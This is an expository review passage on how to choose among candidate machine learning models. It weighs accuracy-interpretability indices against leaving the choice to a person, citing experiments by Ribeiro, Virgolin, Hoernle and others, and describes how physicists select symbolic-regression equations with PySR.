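In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, when accuracy fell from 97% to 76%, trust fell by 0.1 for people who saw faithful explanations, 0.4 for those who saw none and 0.5 for those who saw random words. An additive index would not produce this pattern, because a given gain in accuracy raises the total by the same amount at every level of interpretability. On a rough calculation, the difference between the drops of 0.1 and 0.5 is a little over two standard errors, so it could still be due to chance.

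Stretching or squeezing the rating scale would not fully fix this, because the ratings also seem to violate the independence that any additive formula needs. Faithful and random words tied at 97% accuracy, but faithful words were clearly ahead at 76%. This is only one experiment, though, and the faithfulness of four highlighted words is not the same as the interpretability of a whole model.

Whether accuracy dominates depends on the range of accuracies compared. It clearly did across the whole experiment, but hardly anyone choosing a model has a candidate that is wrong 97% of the time. With no explanation, raising accuracy from 76% to 97% increased trust by 0.4 points. At 76% accuracy, showing faithful words instead of random ones made the same difference. Neither accuracy nor interpretability contributes a fixed share of trust that an analyst could use as its weight in an index.

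It would be a mistake in any case to choose weights to match people's trust, because the index would also reproduce their errors, such as giving credit for a stated accuracy of 50%. Yin and colleagues changed how far people followed identical predictions by changing one sentence about accuracy, even though the predictions deserved the same reliance. Interpretability's weak effect on trust is also no reason to drop it from the index, because people may undervalue something that would help them.

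If interpretability matters because it helps people predict a model's behaviour, as Shen argues, its weight in an index should vary with how much other evidence they have instead of being fixed. A lender with years of data on similar customers can rely mostly on test results, while a hospital with new equipment and a different mix of patients has more to gain from a model its doctors can inspect.

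Appropriate reliance is a better standard than trust for judging an index, but the overall accuracy of people's decisions is a poor measure of it. On a task like Lai and Tan's, an index that encouraged people to obey the model blindly would look excellent by that measure. A fair test would give people models with high and low scores on the index, include plenty of cases that each model gets wrong, and count how often people overrule the model when it is wrong and when it is right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closest to this, but they used only two unusual apartments and did not set out to test an index.

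## Leaving the final choice to a person

An analyst doesn't have to let a formula name the winner. They can discard the dominated models, show the rest to someone who knows the problem, and let that person choose. Freitas made the case for this in 2004, and it rests on three claims:

1. Every method needs a subjective judgement from somebody, because the best candidates are good at different things.
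2. People who set weights make that judgement before any candidates exist. People who choose from a Pareto front make it after seeing them.
3. The person also knows things about the problem that no score contains.

### Judging after seeing the candidates

Critics of the Pareto approach object that it makes the choice depend on the user's taste. Freitas replies that a weighted formula does too, because somebody has to pick the weights. Somebody also has to pick the tolerance in a priority ordering and the code that turns an equation into bits. All of these methods require a subjective judgement, but some judgements are easier to check than others. Someone who chooses after seeing the candidates can nearly always find a reason to prefer the one they wanted, whereas a hospital that publishes its weights before it trains any models can't quietly change them when its preferred model loses.

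Freitas calls setting weights in advance a very uninformed decision, because the user has no results to look at yet. A user might say beforehand that accuracy matters far more than size, but may well change their mind after seeing that the tree with 95% accuracy has 288 more nodes than the one with 92%.

An analyst could instead run the learning algorithm several times with different weights and compare the results. Freitas objects that the analyst has no way to know which weights to try or how many runs to do, and that each run wastes time re-evaluating candidates from earlier runs. These are good objections when the algorithm is still searching for models, but they matter little when choosing among five finished models, because the analyst can try a hundred sets of weights in a second. However, an analyst who adjusts the weights until a model they like ranks first has in effect chosen it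 by hand.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of knowledge that scores leave out. A company that recommends articles may prefer a less accurate model that gives little weight to signs of clickbait, because its staff believe that clickbait drives readers away in the long run. The staff can't measure this effect for each candidate model, but they can see which features a model relies on. To apply their knowledge, they need to inspect the models themselves, because a chart of accuracy against node count doesn't show those features.

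In 2024 Freitas himself called the Pareto approach a "double-edged sword". It gives users more freedom, but the sets of models are often so large that users may find it difficult to choose. He thinks leaving the choice to the user is usually fine in academic research, where nobody will use the chosen model. In real applications, somebody has to commit to one model. Automatic shortlists don't solve this, because they tend to ignore the user's preferences.

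If 1,000 models were scored on five unrelated qualities, about 157 would be on the front. A user who compared those two at a time, keeping the winner, would need 156 comparisons to find a favourite, which would take more than five hours at two minutes each. It is much simpler to ask the user for minimum standards first. Freitas notes that users often care about only one region of the front, and a user can describe such a region without setting any weights by asking for a model that is "at least 90% accurate and no more than 50 nodes".

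### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether letting people choose between two classifiers works better than choosing by test score. The first was the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers and posters' names. The second used the same algorithm, but the researchers first removed many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. They tried both on 1,638 web pages, half about atheism and half about Christianity.

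| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get half of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned very little of general use. Anyone who went by the newsgroup test would have picked it. An index that gave both classifiers the same interpretability score because they were the same kind of model would also have ranked it higher.

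The researchers recruited crowd workers who had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each worker saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for up to six documents, with up to six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions with 100 people each. Two versions used LIME, and the other two used a cruder method that removes influential words until the prediction changes. For each method, one version used documents chosen at random, and the other used documents chosen to cover as many important words as possible between them.

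People were good at spotting the better classifier in all four versions. They did better with LIME than with the cruder method, and choosing the documents deliberately helped a great deal. The choice of evidence therefore matters even when a person makes the decision, and in this experiment an algorithm chose it.

This is the strongest evidence that a person's choice can be better than one based on a score, but it comes from a single pair of classifiers with an unusually obvious flaw. A medical model's flaw might be harder to notice, such as reliance on a blood test that sounds reasonable. The participants also judged from explanations and documents, apparently without seeing the test scores. People respond readily to accuracy figures, so someone who knew that one classifier had scored 94% might have trusted it anyway.

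Even people trained in machine learning can misjudge a model if they see only its predictions. In another experiment by the same team, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten predictions from a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies. The researchers had deliberately trained it on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing which parts of the pictures it used, 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

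### When statistics and people prefer different models

Hoernle, Gal and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations*, compared a statistical choice of model with one based on human understanding. They used recordings from a museum exhibit in New York where students plant trees and steer water between four habitats. Their models divide an eight-minute recording into periods of steady water flow, so that a teacher can talk the class through what happened. One setting, the stickiness, controls how long the periods tend to last. The team tested models with ten stickiness values from 1 to 700, a model that estimates the stickiness from the data, and a baseline with random periods.

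Two statistical criteria that approximate predictive accuracy were both best at a stickiness of 5. The team then tested 240 people. Some saw images from two neighbouring periods and decided which period another image belonged to. They did best with a stickiness of 100 to 150 and got 82% right at 100. Others looked for the odd one out among five images. Their highest score was 83%, at a stickiness of 200, although this test had no clear peak once the team allowed for differences between participants and recordings. With random periods, people got 53% right on both tests.

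The statistical criteria selected a model that split the recording into pieces too short for people to make sense of. The model that estimated its own stickiness was a compromise. It ranked fifth on the statistical criteria, and people got 72% and 70% right with it. Hoernle and colleagues recommend it when testing people is impractical.

The participants in this study took a test instead of choosing a model themselves, and their scores showed which model suited them. This avoids asking people how well they think they understand something. But an answer counted as correct if it matched the model's own division into periods, so a model could score well with clear periods that didn't reflect what the students had done. The study also used only two recordings.

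### Learning what a user finds interpretable

*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) describes ML-PIE, a system that involves the user in the search for a model. ML-PIE evolves a population of equations and, while it runs, shows the user two at a time to pick the more interpretable one. A small neural network trained on these choices predicts how interpretable that user would find any other equation, based on six properties such as its length and its number of constants. The search favors equations that are accurate and score well on this personal measure. To limit the user's effort, the system shows the equations for which the network's predictions are least certain.

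At the end, the user gets a front of equations and decides which one is both accurate enough and interpretable enough. Virgolin and colleagues describe this as a final call on trustworthiness. A combined index is meant to compute that judgement.

The team tested ML-PIE with 61 engineering students in Italy and Sweden, on house prices in Boston and credit decisions in Germany. After each run, the students compared equations from their own run with equally accurate ones from searches that had used a standard measure. That measure was either size or a formula that an earlier study had fitted to survey answers from 334 people. The students didn't know which equation came from which search. The table gives the margins among the more complex equations.

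| Compared with | House prices | Credit decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Survey-based formula | ML-PIE by almost 15% | ML-PIE by 10% |
| Plain size | ML-PIE by 20% | Plain size by about 7% |

These margins are modest. If every comparison had a winner, a 20-point margin means students preferred the personal equation 60 times in 100. Among simpler equations, the measure used in the search hardly mattered. Virgolin and colleagues say plain size won because simple sums already predict credit decisions fairly well, so the equations differ in little besides length.

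Personal equations were also somewhat less accurate. In the middle of the front, their average squared error on unseen house prices was 28.9, compared with 24.2 for equations from the search that used plain size. The students compared equations of similar accuracy, so the preference margins don't reflect this difference.

These preferences may have little to do with understanding. The students saw variables with names like x₅ and x₁₂, and nobody told them what the variables meant. In about half of the runs, the system collected at least 100 answers in roughly ten minutes, or at most about six seconds per answer. The screen also displayed each equation's size, which may have swayed some answers. So the experiment measured which equations look simpler at a glance. It didn't test the final judgment of trustworthiness, because the last set of questions asked only about interpretability.

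### Personalised models that worked no better

Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tested whether tailoring a model to its user helps with a task. They trained 92 generalised additive models to predict demand for rental bikes. The models were about equally accurate but differed in how many features they used, how detailed their curves were, whether some curves could only rise or only fall, and how many pairs of features they combined.

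The 108 participants, all with at least two years of management experience, played managers at a fictional bike-rental company. They rated how helpful various models were for drawing business conclusions. For 53 of them, an algorithm used the ratings to pick a final model. The other 55 got one of the 92 models at random. Everyone then wrote five insights from their final model, and the researchers scored each from 0 to 6.

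The personalised group averaged 1.82 and the random group 1.88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups rated usefulness almost identically, at 5.98 and 5.97, and didn't differ significantly on ease of use or mental effort. Rosenberger and colleagues acknowledge that scores below 2 suggest most people only described the curves, so a harder task might have separated the groups.

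The 53 personalised users ended up with 44 different models, which the paper presents as evidence that people need different things from a model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because assigning the 92 models at random would have given 53 people about 40 different ones. The paper also reports that individual users rated some settings consistently, which is better evidence of real preferences, though a few ratings can look consistent by chance.

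Because an algorithm made the final pick, this study tested the value of following people's preferences more than the value of letting them choose. The results for following preferences are discouraging. When all the candidates are accurate and readable, it may not matter much which one a person gets. Letting a person choose is more useful when some candidates have a flaw the person can recognise, as in the newsgroup experiment.

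### How physicists choose an equation

Researchers who use symbolic regression face this choice all the time. PySR, a popular program for it, returns a front with the best equation it has found at each size, and also suggests one of them. Cox, Grundler and Li (2026), in *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*, give the score behind the suggestion:

score = −(change in log error) / (change in complexity)

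Complexity is the number of nodes in the equation. PySR suggests the equation with the largest drop in error for each node added, which is one way to find the knee of the front. Two physics papers from 2026 explain why their authors didn't simply accept the suggestion.

Behmer, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman-α Forest Emulator*, study how hydrogen between galaxies absorbs the light of distant quasars. Simulating this takes so much computation that researchers use an emulator, a statistical model that imitates the simulations. The team wanted a short equation for how the emulator's output changes with each of 11 physical parameters, such as the density of matter. In early runs with a limited search, PySR found equations for 6 of the 11 parameters that fitted the data well without including the parameter. Such a useless equation would still score very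 well on any index of accuracy and length.

Behmer and colleagues therefore replaced PySR's choice with written rules:

- An equation is valid only if it uses the parameter, has no constant larger than 100 in size, and has a usable slope that isn't zero.
- If no equation on the front is valid, PySR runs again from a new random start.
- Among the valid equations, the team takes the simplest one whose error is within 10% of the lowest.
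- The team calls that equation faithful if its slope is typically within 25% of the emulator's.

Slopes matter because physicists would use the equations to forecast how precisely future data could measure each parameter. An equation can predict well and still have a very inaccurate slope. The equation for the strength of black-hole feedback had an average error of only 0.38%, but its slope was typically off by 77%. For another parameter, the most accurate equation contained the constants 1601.11 and −1598.32, which almost cancel out. The rules excluded it in favour of an equation half as long with about three times the training error.

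The rules picked a different equation from PySR's for 8 of the 11 parameters, but this didn't change which parameters had a faithful equation. Changing the search had a larger effect. When the team set PySR to match the emulator's slopes as well as its values, the number of faithful equations rose from five to nine. They settled on a weight of 5 for the slopes after some trial and error, a solution they call "a bit ad-hoc". They had first used this judgement to reject finished equations, but now they made it before the search, when they set the weight.

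Cox and colleagues, who study collisions between heavy nuclei, ran PySR 25 times for each problem and kept two equations from each run, the most accurate and the one PySR suggested. They excluded any equation that goes to infinity within the range of the data. Among equations with similar accuracy they preferred the simpler, and if these still differed noticeably in shape, they chose the one that looked most like the predictions of a neural network trained on the same data. When several candidates remained, they favoured equations that appeared repeatedly.

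A program could apply Behmer and colleagues' rules because each one includes a number. Cox and colleagues state their criteria but use their own judgement to interpret words like "similar" and "noticeably", so another team with the same 50 equations might choose differently. In both cases the physicists could say why they rejected an equation, and a program can usually check a reason that someone can state. Human and automatic choice therefore differ less than they first appear to, although people are still needed to notice new kinds of failure.

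### Tools for browsing candidates

Choosing from a front also assumes that the right model is on it, and a front based on node count can leave out the model an expert would find easiest to follow. *rEGGression* (de França and Kronberger, 2025) is a tool for looking beyond the front. It stores every equation that one or more searches have visited and recognises when parts of them are equivalent, so 2x and x + x count as the same.

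The user types commands to explore the collection. They can ask for the ten most accurate equations with fewer than eight nodes, or for those that contain a particular pattern. An engineer who sees oscillations that die away could ask for equations that multiply an exponential by a cosine. They can also exclude a pattern, add their own equation to see how well it fits, or list the pieces that appear most often in good equations. The tool accepts results from PySR and several other programs.

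De França and Kronberger argue that automatic selection can't take such expectations into account. Their demonstration on battery data shows that browsing isn't always enlightening. The most successful patterns it lists are nearly all sums of a few unspecified terms, and it counts a + (b + c) and (a + b) + c as different patterns. The search had evaluated 100,000 equations, so a user without a good question to start from would face a far worse version of the problem Freitas described. The tool also has no graphical display.

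*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) displays thousands of small decision trees of nearly equal accuracy in a web browser, so that users can compare them and keep those that fit what they know. Both papers demonstrate their tools with worked examples rather than user tests. It is still unknown whether people who browse end up with better models than people who accept the program's suggestion. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by repeating Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with a longer list of candidates.

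### What can go wrong when people choose

People may favour what they already know. Cox and colleagues' use of a neural network to break ties is a mild example, though they had a sensible reason, since the network was generally more accurate and more consistent from run to run. But where data are scarce, the network could be wrong, and the chosen equation would then reproduce its error. The risk is greater in science, because an expert who rejects every unfamiliar equation will never discover a new one. It helps to distinguish equations that contradict measurements from those that only look odd, and to test the odd ones on new data before discarding them.

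Different people may also choose different models. Virgolin and colleagues used each student's personal measure to rank about 9,000 equations, then compared the rankings on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the average for unrelated rankings. Pairs of students averaged about 0.13, which is close agreement, although some pairs differed much more. Part of the agreement arose because every student's network started by imitating the same survey-based formula.

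People seem to agree more easily when asked about a flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark words that the original newsgroup classifier shouldn't use, retrained it without those words, and repeated the process over three rounds. When the documents were well chosen, the workers marked about 200 words on average, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of these. Each person spent less than four minutes on a round, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the new web pages. If users can't agree on a model, it may be worth asking whether they disagree about a fault or only about a preference.

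A human choice can be hard for others to repeat or check. Even the list of candidates may change, since Behmer and colleagues' searches can give different equations when started in the same way. Hand-picked results can also contain slips that no rule would catch. One of Cox and colleagues' published equations is supposed to predict the quantity v₂ from two properties of nuclear matter, but as printed it contains v₂ itself, presumably because someone mixed up the labels. A written record of the candidates, the choice and the reasons would at least let others follow what happened.

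Choosing after seeing the scores also makes the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose 20 models are all truly 90% accurate, and an analyst tests each on 300 cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, the highest score will be about 93% through luck alone. Models tested on the same cases tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. An index that picks the top score has the same problem. In both cases, the analyst can get a fairer estimate by holding back some data and testing only the chosen model on them.

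Finally, the person who chooses a model often does not bear the consequences. Freitas's ideal user knows the subject and acts on the predictions, which at a lender describes a loan officer, not an applicant. The officer may like a short scorecard because it is quick to explain, but its lower accuracy harms the applicants who are wrongly turned down. In the clickbait example, too, the staff were thinking of the company's interest in keeping its readers. None of the studies above asked people to choose a model that would make decisions about them. Applicants or patients could hardly inspect dozens of models, but they could help set the minimum standards a model must meet to reach the shortlist.
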